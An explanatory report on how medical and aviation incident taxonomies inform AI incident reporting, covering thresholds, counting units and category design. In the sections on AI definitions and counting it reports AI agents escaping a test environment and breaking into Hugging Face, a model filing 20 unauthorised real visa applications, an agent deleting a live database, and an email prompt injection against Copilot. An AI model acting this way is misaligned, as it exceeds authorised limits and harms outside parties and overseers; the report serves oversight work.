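# What medical and aviation incident taxonomies teach the design of AI incident reporting

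## Incident reports, records and taxonomies in medicine, aviation and AI

An incident reporting system collects people's descriptions of events that went wrong and sorts them so that others can learn from them. Hospitals and aviation authorities have run such systems for decades. NASA has taken confidential reports from American pilots since 1976, and England has kept a national database of patient safety incidents since 2003. Volunteers and researchers fill public databases of AI incidents, largely from the news. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring incident reports from AI companies.

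An *incident* here is an event that caused harm or could have, though each reporting system sets its own threshold for what it accepts. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused harm but did not.

### From a nurse's report to a national total

Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward in England sets an infusion pump to give a patient morphine at 10 millilitres an hour instead of 1. Half an hour later a colleague can barely wake the patient, stops the pump and gives the antidote. The patient recovers by evening. NHS England's *LFPSE event question flow* (2026) sets out the questions on the form that the nurse would then fill in.

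The nurse first chooses what kind of event to record (an incident, rather than a risk, an outcome or an example of good care) and describes what happened in free text. The nurse then ticks "medications" in a list of things involved, names morphine, and selects "too much" as the way the drug was involved. If the nurse answers that a device delivered the drug, there are more questions about the pump's manufacturer, model and serial number, and its part in what went wrong. The nurse also grades physical harm on a five-step scale from none to fatal, grades psychological harm separately, and can suggest how to stop it happening again.

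The nurse has written a *report*, which is one account of an event from one source. The ward pharmacist who examines the pump that afternoon might file another. A *record* is the database entry for the event, and it may merge several reports. In England, the hospital's own risk management software usually holds the record first. NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems* explains that the software then sends it automatically to the national system, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE).

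The *schema* is the full set of fields that a report or record must or may contain, with their permitted answers. A *taxonomy* is the organised list of categories behind the classifying fields. The free-text box and the pump's serial number are part of the schema but not of any taxonomy. Usage varies, and NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) uses "taxonomy" for the whole set of questions and answers.

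A *code* is a category assigned to a record, and the *coder* is whoever assigns it. On this ward the coder is the nurse, who is at the end of a bad shift and probably has no training in classification. In other systems the coder is a specialist who reads the narrative months later, or a computer program.

Two coders working independently might code the same narrative differently, one as a medication error only and the other as a medication error and a device problem. *Agreement between coders* is how often independent coders give the same event the same code. Researchers often express it as kappa, which corrects for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. High agreement does not guarantee *validity*, which is whether the codes capture what they are meant to capture. Every coder might agree that a member of staff used the pump incorrectly, because the narrative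 describes it that way. If an engineer later finds that the keypad sometimes registers one press as two, the code they all chose was wrong.

Finally, NHS England includes the record in its national statistics. For January to March 2026 it counted 829,300 events, of which 804,069 were incidents. The morphine overdose would count as one incident and, if the nurse graded the physical harm as moderate, as one of the 35,221 incidents in that category. The breakdown by things involved would count it twice, under medications and under devices, so adding up the categories in that breakdown does not give the number of incidents. The national total counts only what somebody recorded, so it does not measure how often things go wrong in English hospitals.

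### What happened, why it happened and what harm it did

A taxonomy can classify the morphine overdose by what happened (the patient got too much of a drug through a pump), why it happened (for example, a confusing keypad or a short-staffed ward) or what harm followed.

Medicine has formal names for all three. In *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009) define an *incident type* as a category of incidents that share agreed features. A *contributing factor* is a circumstance, action or influence that people think played a part in an incident's origin or development, or that raised the risk of one. The *degree of harm* covers the severity and duration of the harm and any treatment it requires. Systems record the degree of harm on a *severity scale*, an ordered set of grades. In their example of an incident type, which is close to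 the case above, a wrongly set pump delivers an overdose of sedative and the patient stops breathing. They assign this incident to both "medication" and "equipment".

Another of their examples shows why the three need separate fields. A nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. In one version a colleague spots the mistake before the blood flows; in a second the blood goes in but happens to be compatible; in a third it is incompatible and the patient dies. The mistake and its causes could be identical in all three, and only the harm differs. A hospital that files these events by harm alone will put them in three different places and may never notice that they are the same problem. (Runciman and colleagues reserve "near miss" for the first version and call the second a "no harm incident". Under the broader definition used here both are near misses.)

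Aviation separates the three in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes separate lists of values for events, explanatory factors and injury levels. A single list can still mix events with their explanations. *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2013), from the CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team, requires coders to assign both "system/component failure" and "loss of control" when an engine fails and the crew then loses control. Both categories describe what happened, but the engine failure also partly explains the loss of control. The team deliberately uses double coding to record every pertinent element of an accident, but someone counting categories cannot tell from the codes alone which event led to the other.

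*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing AI incident taxonomies into those that classify causes and those that classify harms. It has no separate family for plain descriptions of the event, such as "too much medication" in medicine or "runway excursion" in aviation. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy classifies causes. Its coders record a system's purpose, its technology and the technical failure, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". The AI Harm Framework, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies harms. It separates tangible harm from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.

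### What the reports are for

Which fields a schema needs depends on what its owner wants to do with the reports, and owners usually want several things at once.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports almost entirely so that people can learn from them. According to NASA ASRS's *CALLBACK From the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, it grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 and began work on 15 April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, funds it, but NASA runs it as a neutral third party so that pilots do not have to admit mistakes to their regulator. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the FAA grants limited immunity to people who report. In a directive it has since replaced, the European Union (2003) likewise named the prevention of accidents and incidents as the sole objective of occurrence reporting. For learning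 how to prevent accidents, the narrative and the contributing factors are the most useful parts of a report.

Accountability requires nearly the opposite. A regulator has to know which organisation was responsible, when it found out and whether the event met a legal definition, and a promise of confidentiality makes this harder. England's arrangements combine the two purposes somewhat awkwardly. NHS England tells people on *Record a patient safety event*, the page for its public forms, that it does not investigate individual reports or reply to them, and it directs complaints elsewhere. Yet hospital staff completing a record in LFPSE also have to consider whether they are legally required to notify the Care Quality Commission, the health care regulator, and whether a statutory duty of candour applies.

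An analyst looking for statistical trends needs fixed answers, definitions that stay the same from year to year, and a measure of *exposure*, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred, such as flights or patient days. For alerting others, speed and exact identification matter more than any category. According to NASA ASRS's *program briefing*, ASRS staff send alerting messages to people who are in a position to correct a problem. Those people need to know which airport or model of pump is involved, which is one good reason to include a serial number field on the form.

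A field designed for one purpose can mislead people who read it as if it served another. The list of "things involved" on the English form exists to pick out records for partner bodies, such as the medicines regulator, and to bring up the right follow-up questions. NHS England explains that the list is not a taxonomy of incident types, though it looks like one. Most incidents fall under "none of the above", as the designers expected. Medications, devices and IT systems come next, but that ranking is weak evidence about what most often goes wrong in English hospitals.

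Sidhu and colleagues compare drafts and proposals for AI incident reporting from the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and CSET, and find considerable differences in the technical information requested. They attribute these differences to a lack of consensus about the purpose of incident reports, which could be to support causal analysis, flag cases that deserve investigation or supply data for finding patterns.

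### The systems in medicine, aviation and AI

The most ambitious medical scheme is the World Health Organization (WHO) project called the International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS), whose framework has ten main classes. Runciman and colleagues agreed definitions for 48 of its key concepts. Despite the project's name, WHO's *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009) states that the framework "is not a classification" but an information model.

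In the United States, the Common Formats are standard definitions and forms for reporting patient safety events. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal body, coordinates them under a 2005 act of Congress (AHRQ, *Common Formats*). Hospitals can use them to share safety data voluntarily with outside bodies called Patient Safety Organizations. Version 1.2 of the hospital form for medication events, reproduced in LOINC's *Patient Safety Event Report*, has 31 questions.

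Medication errors also have their own severity scale, the index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). Fifteen organisations founded the council in 1995. The index has nine grades, from A, for circumstances that could cause an error, to I, for an error that may have contributed to or resulted in a death. NCC MERP's *Types of Medication Errors* dates the index to 1996, and the council last revised the index in October 2022.

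NHS England launched LFPSE in July 2021 to replace the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), which took in about 30 million records between October 2003 and its closure in June 2024. NHS England notes that NRLS mostly assigned each incident a single specific type, while LFPSE has more fields that accept several answers, and that this difference matters when comparing the two.

In aviation, ICAO maintains the taxonomy for its Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP). ECCAIRS, the European system for storing and exchanging occurrence reports, is based on the same taxonomy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now handles the taxonomy's detailed management, according to its *The role of Taxonomies*. The CAST/ICAO occurrence categories are a shorter, high-level list. ICAO and the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) set up the joint team behind them in 1999 because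 the lack of common terms hindered the analysis and sharing of safety data, according to SKYbrary's *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) deals only with causes. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) presented it in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the FAA, after it had been developed and tested in the US military. They complained that most accident databases were not based on a theory of human error, although human error played a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents.

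The AI Incident Database (AIID), which Sean McGregor described in a 2021 paper, is a public collection of reported harms and near harms. It took aviation as its model. AIID's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives shared accident databases part of the credit for the safety of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. It does not estimate their share, and better equipment and training account for some of the fall. AIID hosts several taxonomies, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

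The OECD runs an AI incidents monitor that draws on reputable news media. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which it intends as a global benchmark.

Three laws require companies to report AI incidents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires reports of "serious incidents", which mainly cover harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including some events that precede any harm. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, adopts California's definition.

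### How AI differs from medicine and aviation

The wrongly set pump harmed one patient. One AI model is deployed in many places, so a flaw in it can appear in thousands of products and conversations on the same day. This difference is partly one of degree, since a faulty drug or aircraft design also reaches many people. But medicine and aviation have a natural unit to count, the patient or the flight, and AI often has none. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count repeated failures of the same kind as one incident or many.

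AI systems also change within months. A developer may have replaced the model before anyone has finished classifying the incident, so a record that names the product without its version may not identify what failed. Categories also become outdated quickly. Sidhu and colleagues remark that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models.

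Outsiders rarely see the logs of an AI incident, and this is the hardest difference to design around. In medicine, the nurse was next to the pump and the hospital holds the patient's chart. In aviation, accident investigators usually have flight recorders. In AI, the developer or the company that built a product on the model holds the record of what a user typed, what the model produced and what an AI agent then did, or each holds part of it. The editors of public databases work mainly from press coverage and submissions. Access to the logs does not solve every problem, either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

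Of the three objects of classification, the cause is the hardest for an outside coder to determine. A news story often reports who was hurt, how badly, and roughly what the system did, but it seldom contains enough information to establish why the incident happened. If a schema requires outside coders to enter a cause, they will tend to guess.

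## Deciding what counts as an incident and what one record covers

Before a coder assigns a cause or any other code, the database's owner has chosen a threshold, which determines which events are included, and a counting unit, which determines how much of what happened goes into one record. The threshold affects the choice of unit because a low threshold lets in many repetitions of the same failure.

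### Where aviation and medicine draw the line

ICAO sorts aviation occurrences into three classes in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. An *accident* involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or a missing aircraft, between the first person boarding for a flight and the last one getting off. A *serious incident* is an occurrence in which an accident was highly probable, such as when two airliners avoid a collision only by swerving. An *incident* is any other occurrence that affects or could affect the safety of a flight. The AI Incident Database gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if it burns them while they do so.

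States must investigate every accident and, for all but the smallest aircraft, every serious incident, but an ordinary incident may only need a report. An authority doesn't have to classify an occurrence immediately. The training slides in ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2 Workshop* (2026) include a temporary value, "not determined", for when the damage or injuries are not yet fully known.

The American Common Formats also use three classes, but distinguish them by whether an event reached the patient. An event that reached the patient is an incident, and is also a harm event if it injured them. A near miss is an event that did not reach the patient, which makes the term narrower than it is here. An *unsafe condition* is a circumstance that makes an incident more likely. A faulty keypad on the morphine pump would be an unsafe condition from the day the pump arrived on the ward. If the nurse notices the wrong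 rate before starting the pump, the event is a near miss. If the pump runs at that rate, the event is an incident, even if the patient is unharmed.

Both medical and aviation taxonomies include near misses. A person at the scene can check most of the criteria that separate their categories, such as whether anyone had boarded the aircraft or whether the patient received the drug. The exception is aviation's "serious incident", which requires a judgement about how probable an accident was. ICAO provides a list of examples to guide that judgement.

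### The AI definitions

The AIID's definition of an incident has the lowest threshold of the main AI definitions. It covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can admit an event based on press coverage. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that near harm covers behaviour that would have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The AIID classes harm that has not yet occurred or been detected separately, as an *issue*. Some cases are still hard to decide, partly because AI has no settled definition, and editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules.

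The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it has led to harm. It defines an *AI incident* as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is an *AI hazard*. Paeth and colleagues expect "hazard" to become the standard word and plan to bring the AIID's issues into line with it. But a crosswalk that turned every issue into a hazard and left the incidents unchanged would misclassify near misses. The red-light case, for example, is an incident in the AIID but a hazard under the OECD's definition.

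The EU AI Act defines only the *serious incident*. Sidhu and colleagues point out that neither it nor the American state laws define "incident" on its own. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
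- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not include near misses. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) complained that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's draft guidance narrows at least one of them. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), only significant, large-scale infringements of rights would be reportable.

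The Act uses this definition for two separate duties, and the dates have moved for only one of them. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The European Commission originally said that these rules would apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The amendment does not postpone Article 73 itself, but the reporting duty probably won't apply in practice until then, because it is hard to see how a company could owe a report on a high-risk system before the classification applies. The Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation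 Timeline*.

The other duty, in Article 55, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm. In one, someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results. In another, a developer loses control of a model, and it kills or injures someone. In the third, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1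 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

The remaining kind of incident in the Californian definition requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This narrow provision is the only part of the definition that can include near misses.

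New York's legislators first drafted the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's definition has since replaced it, so both states now exclude the same events.

### Three test cases

Uber's red lights are a near miss in the ordinary sense. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a stranger case from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

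In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, many AI agents (models that act through software tools) escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. California officials, however, said that it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

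The table applies each definition to the three events without considering whether the relevant law covers the company. Except for the two legal answers on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the wording, not rulings.

| Event | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars run red lights and hit nobody | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Not a critical safety incident |
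| A model files 20 real visa applications; none processed | Doubtful | Hazard at most | Not a serious incident | Not a critical safety incident |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | Incident, if the damage counts as harm to property | Serious incident, according to Herbosch | Below the threshold, according to Californian officials |

California's answer on Hugging Face follows from the wording of two clauses in its law. The clause on loss of control requires death or bodily injury, which a break-in to a computer system seldom causes. The clause on deception covers a model that deceives its own developer, not one that attacks someone else's servers. The law's drafters evidently had more violent events in mind. But agents that escape a test and attack an outside company are close to what an aviation authority would call a serious incident, and this law gives the state no right to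 be told about it.

The visa applications pose a different problem, because it is hard to name the harm that nearly happened. Even a definition that includes near harm may therefore exclude the event. It is worth recording because the model took a real action that nobody had authorised. Aviation's criterion, "could affect the safety of operation", would cover an equivalent event without any argument about who was nearly hurt.

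There is a decent case for a high legal threshold. Companies face penalties for failing to report, so they need to know what the duty covers, and "could have caused harm" could describe a great many chatbot conversations. Aviation attaches lighter duties to lesser events, whereas the AI laws mostly set a single threshold and require nothing below it. Below that threshold, companies decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but these disclosures don't show how many similar events other companies kept to themselves. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. That threshold could be far lower than California's, depending on what the task force means by "incident".

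### One occurrence, many reports

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many had happened. Neither company can give a number without first deciding what counts as one incident.

In ECCAIRS, an aviation reporting system, the responsible authority gives each occurrence one file number, and every report of that occurrence goes under it. If two aircraft pass too close to each other, both crews and the controller may file reports. Each report keeps its own identification, but the database holds one occurrence. ICAO tells coders not to give separate file numbers to reports from different people about the same event. The rule works well partly because an aviation occurrence usually has a time, a place and a flight number, so matching the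 reports is not difficult.

The AIID also groups reports of the same event under one incident, though it has less information to work with. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) used a copy of the database containing 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, an average of nearly five reports per incident. In one incident, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. The headline of one linked article gives the number of workers treated as 54, while another article gives the number who went to hospital as 24. Filing the two articles as separate incidents and adding their figures would give a total of 78 casualties.

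Editors link new reports to existing incidents by hand. To help them, Russo and colleagues built a program that ranks existing incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report. Comparing full descriptions as well as titles improved its rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. But every report in their data already belonged to an incident, so the test does not show whether the program can recognise an event that is new to the database, and an editor still has to decide that.

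Deciding where one event stops and the next begins is harder than matching reports, and Paeth and colleagues give several reasons why AI makes this difficult. Some harms have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and the harm to families whose children went into foster care continued after the accusations ended. The editors could treat the whole scandal as one incident or each family as its own. Ongoing disinformation campaigns raise the same difficulty. The editors gave a fake video of Olena Zelenska its own incident number because there was enough reporting on it, but they recorded several broader Russian campaigns as single long-running incidents. What counts as one incident therefore depends partly on how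 journalists chose to report the events.

Other harms recur, as when a translation program makes the same sexist error for thousands of people or a language model invents facts in many conversations. The AIID proposed the *variant* for these cases, meaning an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. This sensibly keeps the repetitions without letting them fill the list. But the definition is hard to apply when the causes are unknown. Paeth and colleagues observe that reports of self-driving car accidents often contain no technical details that would distinguish one from another. Without such details, an editor cannot be sure whether two crashes are variants of one failure or separate failures that look alike.

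### How the Agent Incident Registry merges and splits

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, set out the most explicit merge rules of any AI database discussed here. Their registry (AIR) covers events involving AI agents and similar autonomous systems. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidates, and froze the registry for analysis on 5 September 2026. To find pairs that might describe the same thing, they looked for shared identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed link and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records; without merging, the total would have been almost a quarter higher.

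Kumar and colleagues combine several reports of one event into one record. They also give a campaign a single record, however many malicious files or victims it involves. A security flaw and a later attack that exploits it share a record unless the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of whether anyone suffered harm. The registry never reuses a record's number. If the curator later merges two records, the dropped number becomes an alias for the surviving one, so old citations still work. Kumar and colleagues also keep the mapping from each candidate to its record, which lets outsiders check how they reached their count of 487. Such checks are important because one curator made these decisions and the team's employer sells security products for agents.

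The drawback of the rule is that records count equally even though they differ enormously in size. One record covers a research demonstration whose package drew more than 30,000 genuine downloads, while another covers code that ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

AIR also shows how much the threshold for inclusion matters. It includes events without realised harm and marks in each record whether a real party suffered a real consequence. An agent on Replit, a coding platform, reportedly deleted a live database, which counts as realised harm. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer, so that record counts only as a demonstration. Of the 487 records, 184 involve realised harm, so a registry that required it would have excluded the other 303.

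Few of those 303 are near misses of the kind that pilots report. Researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities account for 280. The other 23 are attacks or failures in actual use that did no harm, and only five of those involved an agent or other system going wrong without an attacker. AIR relies on public disclosures, and nobody publishes anything when a safeguard works. That seems a more plausible explanation for the low count than harmless failures being so much rarer than harmful ones. Including near misses in the definition is necessary for collecting them, but it is clearly not enough.

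### Counting the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 could produce almost any number, depending on the unit.

If we count by campaign, there was one incident, because the agents belonged to one evaluation and attacked one target. The ECCAIRS and AIR rules would both put everything in a single record.

If each record covers one victim, the count is also one, because Hugging Face was the outside organisation that the agents broke into. The count would be higher if the database also treated as victims OpenAI, whose test environment the agents escaped, or any individual users whose data they reached. A schema that counts victims therefore has to define which of these parties qualify.

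If the unit is the run, meaning one execution of the evaluation from start to finish, the count could be anywhere from one to the number of agents. It depends on how OpenAI launched the agents, which an outsider can learn only from OpenAI or someone with access to its logs.

Counting each agent separately gives a large total. The coder also has to decide whether to include agents that helped others but did not touch Hugging Face's systems themselves. Both the choice of unit and the choice of which agents to include could change the total a great deal for the same events.

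The public account also changed within a week. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an attack from end to end, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that a combination of agents, built on two of its models, was responsible. A database that counted campaigns would have kept a single record throughout, provided its editors recognised that both disclosures described the same event. Counting agents instead would have meant raising the count from one to more than one.

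This favours having each AI record cover one occurrence or campaign, with separate fields for the numbers of agents, runs and victims. Editors can then correct those numbers as the facts come in, and regulators can still look up how many agents took part. The 20 visa applications would likewise be one record, with the number of applications entered as 20.

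## How the lists of categories were built

To file the record of the Hugging Face break-in, a coder needs a list of categories that someone has already written. WHO gathered experts from many countries to agree on a framework for all of health care. ICAO and CAST set up a permanent team from industry and regulators to write aviation's categories. US government agencies draft the Common Formats, with separate forms for different settings and kinds of event. Small groups of researchers wrote most of the AI lists.

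### Expert consensus at WHO

Runciman and colleagues cite a survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event", so two hospitals that reported the same number of errors might have meant different things. To address this problem, WHO made an international classification one of the key projects for 2005 of its World Alliance for Patient Safety, launched in October 2004.

The group that drafted the International Classification for Patient Safety had 14 members, from fields including medicine, law, health informatics and classification theory. They began by writing eight principles. The classification had to, among other things, have a stated purpose, be based on concepts rather than words, suit both poor and rich countries, and build on existing schemes. Building on existing schemes saved work but introduced a bias. In *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety: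 the conceptual framework*, Sherman, Castro and colleagues (2009) acknowledge that those schemes came from developed countries and that some members of the group had ties to them.

The group then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts comment on a draft, see a revised version and comment again. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) dates the survey to August to November 2006. It drew 253 respondents in the first round, but only 75 of them, or 30 per cent, answered the second. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety: a Delphi survey* (Thomson, Lewalle and colleagues, 2009) reports that 14 per cent of first-round respondents thought the framework lacked at least one class, though most of these wanted a narrower concept inside an existing class. Respondents also needed a clearer explanation of the classification's purpose,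 even though the project's first principle was to state it. The second-round answers were more positive, but the group then made further significant changes to the main classes, so neither round covered the version WHO published.

Experts reviewed later drafts in person. A "challenge group" that included James Reason, a psychologist known for his work on human error, met in Geneva in April 2008. Speakers of French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean checked whether the concepts made sense in their languages. WHO reports that these experts found the framework fit for purpose. But they judged it without using it in practice, and Sherman and colleagues still listed real-world testing among the remaining work.

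The ten classes of the published framework contain about 600 concepts. The table shows how they might apply to the morphine overdose.

| Class | The morphine overdose |
|---|---|
| Incident type | Medication; medical device |
| Patient outcomes | Heavy sedation, moderate harm |
| Patient characteristics | Age, diagnosis, reason for admission |
| Incident characteristics | Surgical ward, time of day, who reported it |
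| Contributing factors/hazards | Confusing keypad, short-staffed ward |
| Organisational outcomes | Extra staff time, perhaps a complaint |
| Detection | A colleague could barely wake the patient |
| Mitigating factors | The colleague stopped the pump |
| Ameliorating actions | The antidote, an apology |
| Actions taken to reduce risk | Retraining staff, replacing the pump |

This is a good list of things to find out about an incident, but it is less useful for choosing a code. The ten classes are among the 48 key concepts with agreed definitions, but most of the detailed items inside the classes had no definition. WHO's report calls the result "not yet a complete classification".

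### What critics and users made of the framework

The most detailed criticism came from Stefan Schulz, a medical informatics researcher at Freiburg, who applied two formal tests in *Implementation and Use of ICPS in Health Information Systems (HIS)* (2009). In a taxonomy, everything in a subcategory must also belong to the category above it. The ICPS fails this test. For example, it puts "person reporting" under "discovery of incident", but a person is not a kind of discovery. In a classification, the categories must also cover everything without overlapping. Schulz found more than a hundred concepts in several places, such as "healthcare professional", which is under both "people involved" and "person reporting". The concepts also had no unique names or identifiers, which is a serious drawback for software.

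Schulz assessed the framework for DebugIT, a European project on the use of antibiotics, which decided not to adopt it during the project's initial phase. But he thought the framework was well designed as a reporting template. Six years later, Souvignet (2015) repeated the criticism in *Toward a Patient Safety Upper Level Ontology* as a reason to build something more formal.

A human coder can work around "healthcare professional" appearing twice, but the missing definitions cause more trouble. To code deaths that followed medical or surgical complications, an Australian team had to write a definition for every item it used (Mitchell and Faris, 2018, *Operationalising the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety*). The team also rearranged the incident types and contributing factors to reduce overlap. Its data dictionary lets a coder record up to four incident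 types for one death, each at three levels of detail.

In one of WHO's worked examples, the same fall can be classified differently depending on its outcome, a problem that better definitions would not fix. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, gets up at night, slips and falls. If the patient is unharmed, the incident type is "patient accident – fall". If staff find the patient unrousable on the floor the next morning, the incident type is likely to be "clinical management", and the fall becomes a contributing factor. A hospital that counted falls by incident type would therefore miss some of the worst ones. WHO lets each reporting system set its own rules for choosing the principal type, so two systems that both follow the framework could code this patient differently.

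WHO's later field trial, which used 45 written cases, tested a different scheme from the ICPS, one that belongs to WHO's classification of diseases (Forster, Bernard and colleagues, *A World Health Organization field trial assessing a proposed ICD-11 framework*). The ICPS was tested mainly by the people who adapted it. In Denmark, 33 hospital safety experts classified 58 cases with a national version. Belgium produced its own adaptation in 2013, which Medical Data Models (2016) hosts. In South Korea, Hwang, Lee and Park (2013), in *Patient safety incident-reporting items in Korean hospitals*, assessed 40 hospitals' forms by mapping the questions on them onto the framework.

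Users of the ICPS tended to take parts of it or rewrite it. Its vocabulary has probably lasted best. WHO's later guidance, *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems*, still uses the framework's distinction between a near miss, a no harm incident and a harmful incident.

### A standing team in aviation

The CAST/ICAO team includes people from airlines, aircraft and engine manufacturers, pilots' associations, regulators and accident investigation boards. Its list has 36 occurrence categories, each with a name, a short code and a definition of about a sentence. Nearly all of them also have usage notes. These notes are the most important part, because they tell coders what to do when an event could fit more than one category.

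The notes in *Aviation Occurrence Categories* classify an aircraft hitting a hillside according to what the crew was doing. The event is "controlled flight into or toward terrain" if the crew unintentionally flew a controllable aircraft into the hill, and "loss of control" if they had already lost control. It is "low altitude operations" if they were deliberately flying low, as crop dusters do, and "security related" if the pilot meant to crash. A coder who has never seen such an accident can use these rules to reach the same answer as a colleague in another country, provided they both know what the crew was doing.

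Many notes deal with events that belong in several categories. When a mechanical failure leads to a loss of control, the coder assigns only the failure if it made the aircraft uncontrollable, but both categories if the crew could still have flown the aircraft. The coder must never assign "fire after impact" alone, and must assign "runway excursion" whenever an aircraft leaves the runway, even if another event caused it. Under a similar rule, WHO's warfarin patient would have stayed in the count of falls.

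The list has two categories for events that fit nowhere else. "Other" is for an occurrence that the coder understands but that no category covers. "Unknown or undetermined" is for one with too little information, such as an aircraft that has disappeared, or one where the coder expects more facts. An increase in "others" suggests that the list needs a new category, and an increase in "unknowns" suggests that the reports need more detail. With a single "miscellaneous" category, nobody could tell which was happening. Bird strikes were coded as "other" until the team gave them their own category.

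This list would also fail Schulz's tests. Its categories overlap on purpose, and they mix events (a runway excursion) with conditions (icing) and places (the passenger cabin). The team's sample grouping puts navigation errors under both "airborne" and "ground operations". Coders can handle the overlaps by following the notes, but the notes are long, and those on navigation errors alone run to more than a page. The document gives no figures for how often coders agree, so the case for its design rests on the quality of its rules.

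Unlike a project that ends with a published report, a standing team can add a note whenever coders run into a new hard case. The team did so for over a decade, according to its revision log. Some health authorities now work similarly. At Abu Dhabi's health department (DOH), a task force meets every quarter to review users' comments on the department's patient safety taxonomy and gives reasons for the ones it rejects.

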